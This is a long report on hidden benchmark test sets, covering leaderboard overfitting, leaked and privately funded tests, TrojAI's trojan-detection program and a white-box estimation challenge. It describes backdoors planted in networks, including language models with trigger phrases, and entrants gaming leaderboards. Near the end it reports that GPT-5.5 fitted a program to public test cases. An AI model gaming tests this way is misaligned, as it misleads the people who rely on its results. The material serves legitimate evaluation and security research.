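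For example, suppose the step is 0.02 and a team's first submission has an error rate of 0.200. The Ladder reports 0.20. The second submission has an error rate of 0.190, which improves on the first by less than one step, so the Ladder reports 0.20 again. The third has 0.175, and the Ladder reports 0.18. The team never learns that its second submission was slightly better than its first, and the voting attack relies on small differences like this.

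The Ladder works because an error rate between 0 and 1 can improve by a full step of size η only about 1/η times. Almost every answer is therefore "no change", which limits the number of possible sequences of answers, and Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed methods to all of these sequences at once. They prove that, with a suitable step size and with high probability, the reported best is always within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true error rate among the submissions so far. The number of submissions, k, again appears only inside a logarithm, however the developer uses the answers. In exchange, the host does not report accurate scores for submissions that do not set a record.

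The guarantee is weak for a test of MIB's size. With 1,000 items and 104 submissions, the inequality behind the theorem ensures, with 95% confidence, that the reported best score is within only about 0.33 of the true value. The voting attack would gain just 0.07 with that many submissions, even if the host returned every score in full. With 50 items, the theorem guarantees nothing.

In practice, the Ladder does much better than its worst case. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that needs no step size and reports a new best only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They call this test heuristic because it doesn't correct for the number of attempts. When they ran a voting attack adapted to this version on 4,000 hidden labels, the reported score stayed within the range expected for the best of k random lists, while the error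 in Kaggle's usual scoring grew as submissions accumulated. On the real Kaggle submissions, the Ladder changed the ranking of the top ten only slightly.

A team with several accounts can weaken the protection if each account gets its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder then needs a number of items roughly proportional to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt describe how to avoid this by running one Ladder for each position on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

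### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues take a different approach, comparing each hidden score with a public one. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, needs a public data set, a hidden one (the holdout), a threshold such as 0.04, and a budget:

1. Compute the method's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, return the public average.
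3. Otherwise, return the hidden average with random noise added, draw new noise for the threshold, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

A developer whose method works equally well on the public and hidden sets learns only that the scores agree. The algorithm reveals information about the hidden items mainly when a method has overfitted the public ones, and even then the added noise limits how much the developer can learn. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the number of overfitted methods reaches the budget. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden items.

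The constants in the proof are again impractical. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that 104 answers are all within 0.1 of the truth would take about 1.4 million hidden items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values for direct use. Their own experiment used 10,000 hidden examples, a threshold of 0.04 and much less noise than the proof requires. The algorithm still prevented the false 63% result on random data, though its answers could be off by up to 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried real information, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

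The published descriptions of MIB mention neither algorithm, and no interpretability leaderboard appears to use one. MIB could adopt the Ladder without new tasks or data, because the Ladder only changes what the leaderboard displays. The version without a step size needs a separate result for each item. The causal variable track has these results, but CMD does not and would need an adapted test.

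Thresholdout is less suitable for MIB because it treats any large gap between public and private scores as overfitting. The indirect object sentences in the private set contain unfamiliar names and objects, which could produce such a gap and use up the budget without any overfitting.

### Leaks and partly private tests

Limiting what the scores reveal doesn't help if the test items leak. The ARC Prize, a competition built on colored-grid puzzles, separates its tasks by how many people and companies may have seen them. (Its benchmark, ARC-AGI, is unrelated to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge in MIB.) *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. The public tasks show entrants what to expect. The organizers use 120 semi-private tasks for the leaderboard during the competition and another 120 private tasks for the final scores.

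The semi-private tasks exist because the organizers also test commercial AI models. Companies like OpenAI and Google do not hand over their models, so the organizers must send the tasks to the companies' servers. Chollet and colleagues accept that these tasks may leak and call the private set only "theoretically free from leakage". Using separate tasks for the running leaderboard and the final scores also mattered in the 2025 competition because 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions.

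Anyone can download MIB's target models, so the host can run them without sending the private items elsewhere. But this doesn't help if the interpretability method itself depends on a commercial model. Haklay and colleagues' research agent uses Claude, so a host that tested it on a hidden task would have to send the task to Anthropic. Code that entrants upload, such as a featurizer, could also leak the items it processes unless the host cuts it off from the internet and restricts what it can return.

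Developers can also prepare for a type of task when the tasks themselves are hidden. Chollet and colleagues argue that current AI models' performance on ARC-AGI depends on how well their training covers that kind of problem, and that this has created new forms of contamination even though the official tasks are private.

### Publishing only the best of several results

An owner who keeps all the test items secret can still distort a ranking by letting entrants choose which scores become public. On the site Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous language models, and the votes determine each model's rating. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred, and Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Yang and Chen cite its finding that Meta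 tested 27 versions of Llama-4 before a single release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation in which choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the highest rating. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. Experiments on the real site confirmed that a company can gain even from submitting several copies of the same model. Since the copies are equally good, that gain must come from luck. The advantage would fade if the site restarted its vote count after the model's release.

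Correcting a rating requires knowing how correlated the private versions are as well as how many there were, because related versions tend to do well or badly together. Under the correlations that Yang and Chen considered, 27 versions required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders usually know neither the number nor the correlation, so Yang and Chen's method lets an auditor assume a minimum correlation and calculate the largest number of versions for which a published lead would still be statistically significant. One lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard was no longer significant if the developer had tried just three versions, while another remained significant after every correction they applied.

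The calculation can't show how many versions a developer tried, and it doesn't cover versions that the developer kept redesigning in response to scores. A host can solve the problem more directly by publishing every score it computes or by scoring the chosen version again on new items.

### Owners and entrants with shared interests

A developer that pays for a hidden test set may get to see it, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the questions and most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3. Many of the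 mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement.

OpenAI agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, published by The Decoder, reports that Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu confirmed this. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders cannot check whether it kept a verbal promise, and a ban on training would not prevent every advantage. A developer with the solutions can score as many versions of a model as it likes and release the one that scores best, which is a form of adaptive overfitting.

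Differences between published scores do not establish whether OpenAI used the solutions, because differences in how a model is tested could also produce them. In a discussion of the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commenter from Epoch AI wrote that its test of o3-mini gave 11%, while OpenAI had announced one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. The commenter thought that more computing power, extra tools or voting among several answers might explain the higher figure.

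Epoch AI responded by preparing a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It had called this set "unseen-by-OpenAI" in a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, but later clarified that OpenAI would get the questions. The set therefore protects against copied solutions but not against a developer who has its own experts solve the problems. Epoch AI also promised to tell all future contributors about funding and data access before they take part. On *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, its page for the 2026 edition, Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

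The BlackboxNLP competition had a more limited overlap between organizers and entrants. Two of its eight organizers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, are among the seven authors of the entry by Nikankin's team. Arad and colleagues cite that paper with its full list of authors, so the overlap is visible, but they do not say who had access to the private items, who ran the scoring, or whether the two organizers stayed out of either.

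Nothing suggests that the team used private items, and its poor CMD on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 would be surprising if it had. Overlaps are also hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who build a benchmark often develop methods for it too. The results would be easier to judge if the organizers had published a short statement on who could see the private items, or had listed their own entry outside the ranking.

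### Checks on the test owner

The owner of a hidden test set can easily make later changes detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test file before the competition begins. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string. After the competition, the owner releases the file and anyone can recompute the hash. A match proves that the owner did not change the items after seeing the submissions. This procedure is called commit-and-reveal. For an interpretability benchmark, the file should also contain the counterfactual inputs and the scoring code, because changing either could alter the ranking.

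The owner has to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could guess the contents and check each guess against the published hash. This is easiest when the owner hashes each item separately and an item has few possible values. MIB's addition task, for example, allows only 10,000 pairs of numbers. If each item gets its own random string, the owner can safely hash the items separately and later reveal a disputed one without exposing the others. A hash doesn't protect against leaks, because no one can tell from it who saw the file beforehand.

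If the owner of a test releases its items after retiring it, outsiders can look for errors, repeat the scoring, and compare each method's public and private results. The owner then needs new items for the next competition. These are easy to produce for the indirect object task, where a program fills in sentence templates, but much harder for the AI2 science questions, which come from a fixed collection.

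Kaggle uses a second holdout only for the final ranking. In the contest that Blum and Hardt studied, Kaggle divided 12,000 test items into 3,600 for the running leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. Participants could tune to the leaderboard items, but they received no scores on the others until the contest had closed. The bound for methods fixed in advance therefore applies again, with k equal to the number of final submissions. For ten methods and 1,000 items, the margin is about 0.05.

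MIB's private test works like the smaller part of Kaggle's test, and MIB has no separate set that the host scores only once. It would be easy to add one for the indirect object task, but splitting the 50 private multiple-choice items would leave too few for a meaningful comparison.

An outside host can separate the people who run a test from those who want to do well on it. The ARC Prize, for example, runs its competition on Kaggle. But outsiders must still trust the host to keep the items secret and score every entry the same way. An outside host also does not help if the original owner keeps a copy of the items and enters the competition.

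### Errors that outsiders cannot find

Keeping a test secret also means that fewer people can notice its mistakes. When FrontierMath was new, Epoch AI had experts review a random sample of the problems a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a new edition that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

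Correcting the errors raised every model's score but left the ranking similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The uncorrected scores would not have badly misled a reader about which model was best, but for more than a year they understated how much mathematics the models could do.

Publishing the problems might not have exposed the errors much sooner, since a specialist needs several hours to solve a typical one. But in interpretability, outsiders have found faults in answer keys because they could inspect the keys. Miller and colleagues found a mismatch in Conmy's key, and Haklay and colleagues found a mislabeled head in a Pythia model. If those keys had been secret, developers would have seen only disappointing scores and might have blamed their methods.

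Because MIB keeps only its final test items private, outsiders can find any fault that also occurs in the public material. Only the owner can find mistakes unique to the private items, such as a new name that one of the models splits into several tokens, or a science question paired with the wrong counterfactual. A non-competing reviewer who promises confidentiality could check for such mistakes before the test opens. If outsiders see the items only after the owner retires them, they can still report the errors, but developers will have adjusted their methods to a faulty test throughout the competition.

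## Running submitted code on networks its authors never see

Developers who enter MIB know in advance which networks they will have to explain, and they do all the searching on their own computers. The research program TrojAI is the largest trial of the opposite arrangement, in which the test owner hides the networks and runs the developers' code on them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the program in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final account. It was written by the program's own managers, testers and contractors, so it is detailed but not independent.

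A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted mechanism that changes a network's output when a particular trigger appears in the input. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads any with a yellow square.

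In most rounds of TrojAI, entrants wrote a detector, a program that takes a trained network and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. In two rounds in 2024, the task was to remove trojans instead.

### Why entrants sent code

TrojAI's planners had in mind an organization that buys a network from an outside supplier, never sees the training data, and needs an automatic check before using it. If NIST had sent the test networks to the teams and asked for answers, the teams could have monitored their software as it ran, but someone could also have solved the difficult cases by hand. The teams would also have learned what kinds of trojan the test contained and could have built that knowledge into their next detector.

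NIST therefore used sequestered evaluation, in which the test owner runs submitted code on its own machines, using material the submitter never sees. NIST ran the whole analysis on each hidden network without the submitter's help, whereas MIB's host receives only a finished circuit. For official results, a detector also had to be able to retrain itself on a new collection of similar networks.

The arrangement was hard on entrants because research code often works only when its author is there to fix problems, and they could not step in if their detector crashed on NIST's server.

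### From upload to score

An evaluation had five steps:

1. The team packed its detector, with all the software it needed, into a container, a single file that runs the same way on different computers. It uploaded the container to Google Drive and shared it with NIST.
2. NIST's server looked for new containers about every ten minutes. It accepted no incoming connections, so it had to fetch each one itself.
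3. The server copied the container to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own processor cores, memory and graphics chip (GPU), and cut that machine off from the internet.
4. The detector examined the hidden networks and wrote down a probability for each.
5. The server collected the results, computed the scores and updated the public leaderboard. It sent the logs only to the team that had made the submission.

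The isolation protected NIST's computers from unknown code and stopped that code from sending the hidden networks elsewhere. A detector could still leak details of the networks it examined by writing them to the logs. NIST did not vet the containers, but it required every team to name a contact at its institution.

Teams could debug their containers on a separate server with a few public networks and a limit of 30 minutes, according to NIST's *System Architecture*. The limit for official runs was 36 hours. In *Round 3 is Now Live!*, Kulp-McDowall (2020) announced that NIST had raised it from 24 hours because the test set had grown to 288 networks. That left an average of seven and a half minutes per network, so a thorough but slow method could fail just by running out of time.

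If the queue was short, a team could submit roughly every 12 hours, or up to 14 times a week, compared with twice a week in the BlackboxNLP competition. However, a detector that needed the full 36 hours could finish at most four consecutive runs in a week.

### Two hidden collections and a changing metric

NIST divided the networks for most rounds into training, test and holdout collections. It published the training networks with their answers and used the test networks for the leaderboard. It reserved the holdout networks to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test scores, which Reese and colleagues compare to "manual gradient ascent". In the early rounds, NIST ran the best detectors on the holdout networks when each round ended. Later it left all rounds open and used the holdout networks only when the test team asked.

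The first metric was cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, averaged over all networks. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. NIST set the target for the early rounds at half of that, about 0.35.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean network a 99% chance of containing a trojan adds 4.6 to the sum, while one that gives it a 90% chance adds only 2.3. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting them. This improved their scores on hidden networks without making the detectors any better at telling clean networks from trojaned ones.

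NIST eventually made ROC-AUC the main metric. This metric is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher probability of being trojaned than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Adjusting the probabilities doesn't change the score if their order stays the same.

### What the networks cost

Over the whole program, the test team released 19,264 networks, about half of them with trojans. Adding up the collections that Reese and colleagues list gives the following totals:

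| Type of network | Collections | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as spotting malware | 6 | 2,568 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Large language models make up only 1% of the total. The first round devoted to them, in April 2024, had 12 public networks, 12 test networks and no holdout. The evidence from large collections of hidden networks therefore comes almost entirely from smaller and older kinds of model.

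The main reason is the computing time needed to train the networks. Training one of the simpler ones, such as an image classifier, took 5 to 10 hours on an A100, an Nvidia GPU introduced in 2020. The image round of February 2021 had 1,583 networks, with 1,007 for training, 288 for the test and 288 for the holdout. At that rate, they would take between 7,915 and 15,830 GPU-hours, or about 0.9 to 1.8 years on a single A100. The 576 hidden networks account for a little over a third of this.

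The actual training time was higher because NIST also trained 28,235 networks that it left out of the official collections. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* explains that some were spares and others were not accurate enough or had triggers that worked too rarely. The February 2021 round had 1,835 of these excluded networks. If they took as long to train as the round's official networks, the round needed 17,090 to 34,180 GPU-hours in all. The same training time per network can't be assumed for the whole program, since more than half of the excluded networks are small text classifiers from a single round.

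Running the detectors took little compute by comparison. NIST used one server with six GPUs, which it later replaced with four A100s. A hundred submissions that each used one GPU for the full 36 hours would take 3,600 GPU-hours, less than half the lowest estimate for the February 2021 networks.

NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* page now offers the third round's training, test and holdout networks for download, so a new detector's score on the previously hidden networks is no longer a blind result.

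### Tuning to the test networks

A detector that does better on the public training networks than on the test networks has overfitted its training examples. Tuning through repeated submissions would appear instead as a gap between the test and holdout scores.

In August 2020, NIST first checked whether detectors that had met the target on the test networks would also meet it on 100 holdout networks. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five such detectors. Three met the target again, with scores between 0.22 and 0.28, but the other two missed it, with scores of 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the teams "collectively haven't over-fit the test dataset".

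The scores would have revealed a detector that worked only on the test networks, but they are too imprecise to reveal a modest gain from tuning. Their 95% margins were about ±0.08 to ±0.13, so the two misses could be bad luck. Detectors chosen for their good test scores should also do somewhat worse on new networks, even if nobody tuned them.

A copy of one contractor group's code, posted by jiachengyu, includes the test and holdout scores for two of the group's entries. The cross-entropy was 0.30 on the test and 0.28 on the holdout in the first round, and 0.32 and 0.38 in the second. The differences are in opposite directions, and both could be due to chance.

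The program's overfitting study looked at the fourth round, held in February 2021. The testers ran detectors on the training, test and holdout networks and plotted the average cross-entropy of successive submissions. Reese and colleagues discuss the graphs of three teams:

- Perspecta-PurdueRutgers began with a poor detector. Its next three did very well on the training networks but poorly on both hidden collections. The one after that did worse on the training networks and better on the hidden ones, and met the target.
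- TrinitySRITrojAI improved gradually on both hidden collections. Its last submission improved on them again while getting worse on the training networks.
- TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU submitted many detectors but never came close to the target.

The detectors often did better on the training networks than on the hidden ones, but not clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set. The testers therefore found overfitting to the public examples but no sign of tuning through repeated submission.

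This is encouraging, because teams received feedback fairly often and do not seem to have overfitted to the 288 test networks. But the result comes from one round and a few teams, two of which belonged to the same group led by the research institute SRI. The team with many submissions had the most opportunity to tune its detector, but its approach was failing anyway. Reese and colleagues also judge the gap from graphs and do not report its size. If scores varied as much as in the first round, a gap of 0.07 to 0.1 between two collections of 288 networks could be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group with unlimited submissions, so it can't show how much the rate limit helped.

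### Detectors on unfamiliar networks

The test and holdout networks came from the same process as the public ones, so a detector could do equally well on both hidden collections and still fail on networks made differently. To examine this, the testers ran each detector submitted to the second, third and fourth rounds on the networks from the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers.

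Many detectors did poorly on the other rounds, and some did poorly even on their own. ARM-UCSD's entries to the third round, for example, did well on that round's hidden test but badly on the second and fourth rounds. Kulp-McDowall explained that the third round's networks differed from the second's only in adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool by exposing it to inputs slightly altered to fool it. That difference was enough to make ARM-UCSD's detectors do badly on the second round. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did better, as some of its entries to the fourth round also did well on the second round's networks and reasonably well on the third's.

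NIST warns on its *Results* page that leaderboard scores apply only to the specific data set and do not measure a detector's general quality. The testers estimated that the settings they could control in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different networks. They had results for about 300, or 0.00003% of them.

The rules for admitting networks to a round also narrowed the test. In the April 2024 language model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Four teams had detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 on the 12 official test networks. When the testers tried these detectors on 12 leftover networks with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In a 2023 round on question answering, by contrast, the median detector lost less than 0.05 when the triggers were less reliable. Both results are weak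 evidence about detectors built since, but the first is a reason not to trust a perfect score on a dozen similar networks.

Some networks also contained accidental clues. In the April 2024 round, one trigger was the unusual phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". It appeared so often in the trojaned model's training data that the model completed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer". A detector could pick this up without finding out what the trigger did. Later language models had subtler trojans. One answered the user's question properly and then drifted into an advertisement for a fictional product.

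Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can leave another clue. If all the networks in a round start from the same public model, a detector can subtract that model's weights (the numbers set in training) and look for odd changes. NIST trained networks from scratch where it could, partly to prevent this, but doing so was too expensive for language models. Keeping the test networks secret does not remove such clues, because the public training networks contain them too.

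NIST had kept the containers, so it could run old detectors on new networks without asking their authors, which made the overfitting study possible. However, earlier detectors could not load the image networks of September 2022 because of an update to PyTorch, the software library that the networks used. Entrants also had to trust NIST with their code. NIST's *License* page permits staff to use submitted containers for unpublished experiments and to help design later rounds.

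### Clean networks that look trojaned

The test owner knows which networks it planted trojans in, but it can't be sure the others have no similar weakness. A badly trained network may consistently misclassify one kind of sign as another, and a detector may reasonably flag this as a trojan. In October 2020, NIST moved from the second round to the third partly because of concerns about such false positives.

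The testers responded by requiring high accuracy and using adversarial training to make the networks harder to fool. Detectors still flagged ordinary errors as trojans, so teams had to write filters to remove these false alarms.

A harder problem is what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are weaknesses a network learns from ordinary training data. If cows always appear on grass in the training pictures, the network may learn to identify cows by the grass. An attacker could then exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that found the shortcut would have found a real weakness, but it would be marked wrong because NIST's answer key lists the network as clean.

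Testers from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for such cases by taking each team's best detector and listing the clean networks that at most half of these detectors classified correctly. They found 126 among the 1,730 clean networks in the first 12 rounds, or 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds.

These networks are only candidates for natural trojans, since the detectors may have been wrong about them. In the fourth round, the candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean networks, so this training, which was meant to reduce false alarms, may have caused some. In the fifth round, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on the same data set, out of 11 in use. That data set may produce natural trojans, or it may have been unfamiliar to the detectors.

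The testers looked for actual weaknesses in the image classifiers of the 11th round. They optimized patches to make a network misread traffic signs, and tried them in three sizes, on the sign and in the background. Large patches fooled clean and trojaned networks alike. Small patches on the sign most resembled the planted triggers, and optimizing them sometimes led to rediscovery of the trojan. After the testers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

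Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the scores. This is plausible for the 11th round, but only one of that round's 108 clean networks was a candidate. We can infer little from the experiment about the fifth round, where one clean network in seven was a candidate. The testers also left the most direct check for later: whether detectors raise more false alarms on clean networks that are easier to exploit. Elsewhere, the same account describes the problem both as one that TrojAI overcame and as one that persisted throughout the program, and the experiments fit the second description better.

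### What the detectors reveal about a network

TrojAI's detectors are interpretability methods in a limited sense, because each returns a claim about a network but not necessarily an explanation. They fall into two main groups.

Weight analysis searches a network's weights for unusual patterns without running the network on any input. A team from the International Computer Science Institute calculated averages, extremes and other statistics for each layer, then trained a classifier to separate the clean public networks from the trojaned ones. Such methods are fast and did best on smaller models with many examples to learn from. But they output only a probability, which doesn't show what the trojan does or where it is.

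Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input, such as a patch or a phrase, that makes the network switch to a particular answer. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, although it takes much more computing. People can check the recovered trigger by adding it to new inputs and seeing whether the network misbehaves.

The leaderboard did not reward this advantage. Detection rounds scored only the probability, so a detector that recovered the wrong trigger from a trojaned network received full credit if it classified the network as trojaned. A high score is therefore evidence that a method can separate trojaned networks from clean ones, but not that it correctly described the mechanism in any of them.

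Testers from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute studied the mechanisms more directly. They began with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal vectors as long lists of features, most of them zero for any given input. They trained these on a clean question-answering network and on one with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". If an autoencoder had isolated the trojan, the trigger should have changed the active features more in the trojaned network than in the clean one.

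In several layers it did, but so did harmless text without the trigger, so the testers could not conclude that they had found a trojan feature. The experiment used only one trojaned network and one trigger. The testers compared features only at neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city, so they could have missed a feature active only at the trigger itself.

Linear probes gave clearer results. Each probe takes the average internal vector for inputs that trigger the trojan and the average for inputs that do not, then uses the direction between them to classify new inputs. The testers built probes for every trojan in 40 language models made for the April 2024 round, including some that had not qualified. The best layer's ROC-AUC averaged 0.935. Performance usually leveled off after the fourth layer, which suggests that the signal appears early in the model and remains in later layers.

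The result depended mainly on how the testers had planted the trojan. The average was 0.998 when training had placed the malicious response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

The probes also needed examples of the trigger and the response it produced, which a buyer checking an unknown network would not have. Unlike the detectors, the probes and autoencoders were not tested blind, because the people running these experiments already knew what they were looking for. Reese and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders may need more information about a trojan during training to isolate it. Providing that information might help researchers study a known trojan, but it would not be possible in a blind test.

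## Test networks generated from private seeds or built around known circuits

Training took most of the resources needed to make TrojAI's hidden networks. A test owner can save much of that by using a program to generate both the networks and the right answers. The program starts from a seed, a number that determines all its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same network. The owner publishes the program but keeps the seeds of the test networks secret. Developers can then make as many practice networks as they like, and the owner can replace the whole test by picking new seeds.

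Commit-and-reveal also becomes easier, because the owner has to hash only one long random seed, from which anyone can later regenerate every network.

### Predicting a random network's average output

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, held in 2026, was a competition of this kind. Its organizers were the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether advanced AI is safe, and AIcrowd, a company that hosts competitions. (This ARC has no connection with the AI2 Reasoning Challenge or the ARC Prize.)

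The target models are multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The weights are random and untrained. An entrant's program receives one network's weights and a compute budget, and must predict each neuron's average output over random inputs. AIcrowd runs the program on its own machines without internet access.

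AIcrowd computes the correct answers by running each network on about a billion random inputs and averaging the outputs. In Phase 1, a network had 32 layers of 256 neurons, so one input took about 2 × 256² × 32 ≈ 4.2 million operations. A GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations a second could produce the answers for one network in about seven minutes. Even TrojAI's simpler networks took hours to train. Entrants had about 1/15,000 of the compute used to produce the answers for each network.

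AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* defines the score for one network as

score = (mean squared error in the last layer) × max(0.1, C/B)

where C is the compute used and B is the budget. The leaderboard shows the average over all networks, and lower is better. Suppose the last layer has three neurons with true averages of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.51, and a program predicts 0.40, 0.35 and 0.55. The squared errors are 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.0016, with a mean of 0.000967. If the program used 30% of its budget, its score is 0.00029. Using less than 10% brings no further discount, and a program that goes over budget gets the score for predicting all zeros.

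Most entrants could not improve their scores by running a network on more inputs. If a method runs n random inputs, its squared error is about V/n, where V measures how much the outputs vary. If each input takes c operations, the method uses a share cn/B of the budget B. Multiplying the error by this share gives Vc/B, so n cancels out as long as the method uses more than 10% of the budget. To score better, these entrants had to reduce either V or c.

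The organizers of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge changed the networks in each round (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026; *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Budget per network (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

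### A submission that treated public networks differently

AIcrowd ran every Phase 1 submission on 50 public and 50 private networks, and the leaderboard showed the score on the public ones. Teams could submit 50 times a day in Phase 1 and 10 times a day in Phase 2, far more often than the BlackboxNLP competition allowed.

Entrants could easily exploit the public networks, which appear to come from a set of 1,000 that AIcrowd had released with the answers. The last-layer answers for 50 networks are only 12,800 numbers, and the rules allowed submissions to include data files, so a program could recognize a public network from its weights and look up the answer.

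In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, an entrant pointed out a suspicious submission that had used exactly the same amount of compute on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. A program that treats all networks the same way is very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance. The entrant asked whether the public networks would count toward the prizes and whether overfitting to them was allowed.

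Sharada Mohanty of AIcrowd replied that the private networks were meant to reveal such differences, but that neither set would decide the prizes. After each phase, AIcrowd would rerun up to two submissions per team on new networks, generated from seeds not used in either phase. Teams could choose which submissions to rerun; otherwise, AIcrowd would take their two best from the leaderboard. It would use enough new networks to separate close competitors.

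The rerun makes stored answers useless and gives teams no chance to adjust their programs to the new networks, but it does not show what the suspicious submission was doing. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of entrants' write-ups compiled with the help of language models, reports that AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard in August and removed its two top entries. The better of the two had a score nearly 200 times lower than the entry that then took first place. AIcrowd did not publicly explain the removal at the time, so it's unclear whether those entries had used stored answers, cheated the compute counter or done something else.

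The Phase 1 rerun was still in progress when Phase 2 opened. An entrant wrote in the Phase 2 thread that the winners would be announced on November 15. The comparisons below are entrants' own measurements, not results from the official rerun.

### Gains that vanished on new networks

In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, the entrant who had raised the question (skibidi toilet, 2026) reports a score of 8.55 × 10⁻⁸ on the public leaderboard and an expected score of 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ on 100 newly generated networks. The second score is 25% worse.

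The public networks seem to have been unusually easy, so tuning to them may not be the reason. The original forum version of *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one entrant, keenanpepper, drew 20,000 random samples from the full public collection, and only 0.19% of them had an average error as low as that of the 50 leaderboard networks. Another entrant, kaileh57, derived the error a similar method should have on an average network, and the method's actual error on the public networks was 14% lower. Pruning and other departures from the theory could explain part of that difference, but it suggests a method can look better on the public networks without being tuned to them.

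AIcrowd could distinguish between the two explanations fairly easily. As jamesrahenry notes, the grading software runs a plain sampling method for each submission. Nobody tunes this method, so its error measures how hard a set of networks is. If AIcrowd divided each entrant's error by this method's error on the same networks, any remaining gap between the public and new networks would be better evidence of overfitting.

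Some entrants caught overfitting in their own work. The entrant skibidi toilet used a method that randomly rotates a fixed pattern of inputs. All rotations should do equally well on a new network, but one seemed to improve the score by 17.7% on a fixed set of 50 networks. The standard deviation between rotations on that set was about 10.6%, so the gain was about 1.7 standard deviations. The best of a dozen or so equally good rotations would, on average, do that well by chance, and skibidi toilet rejected the change. Another entrant, kaileh57, found settings for dropping unimportant neurons that helped on the development networks but hurt on 24 new ones.

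Automated developers can overfit without being asked to. An entrant called violeta used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to improve a program and later learned from a second language model's audit that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test cases.

### What carries over to every new network

New seeds change the individual networks but not the process that generates them. Mohanty promised that the rerun would use the same distribution of networks as the phase being judged, so a method that relies on a quirk of the whole distribution would keep its advantage in the rerun.

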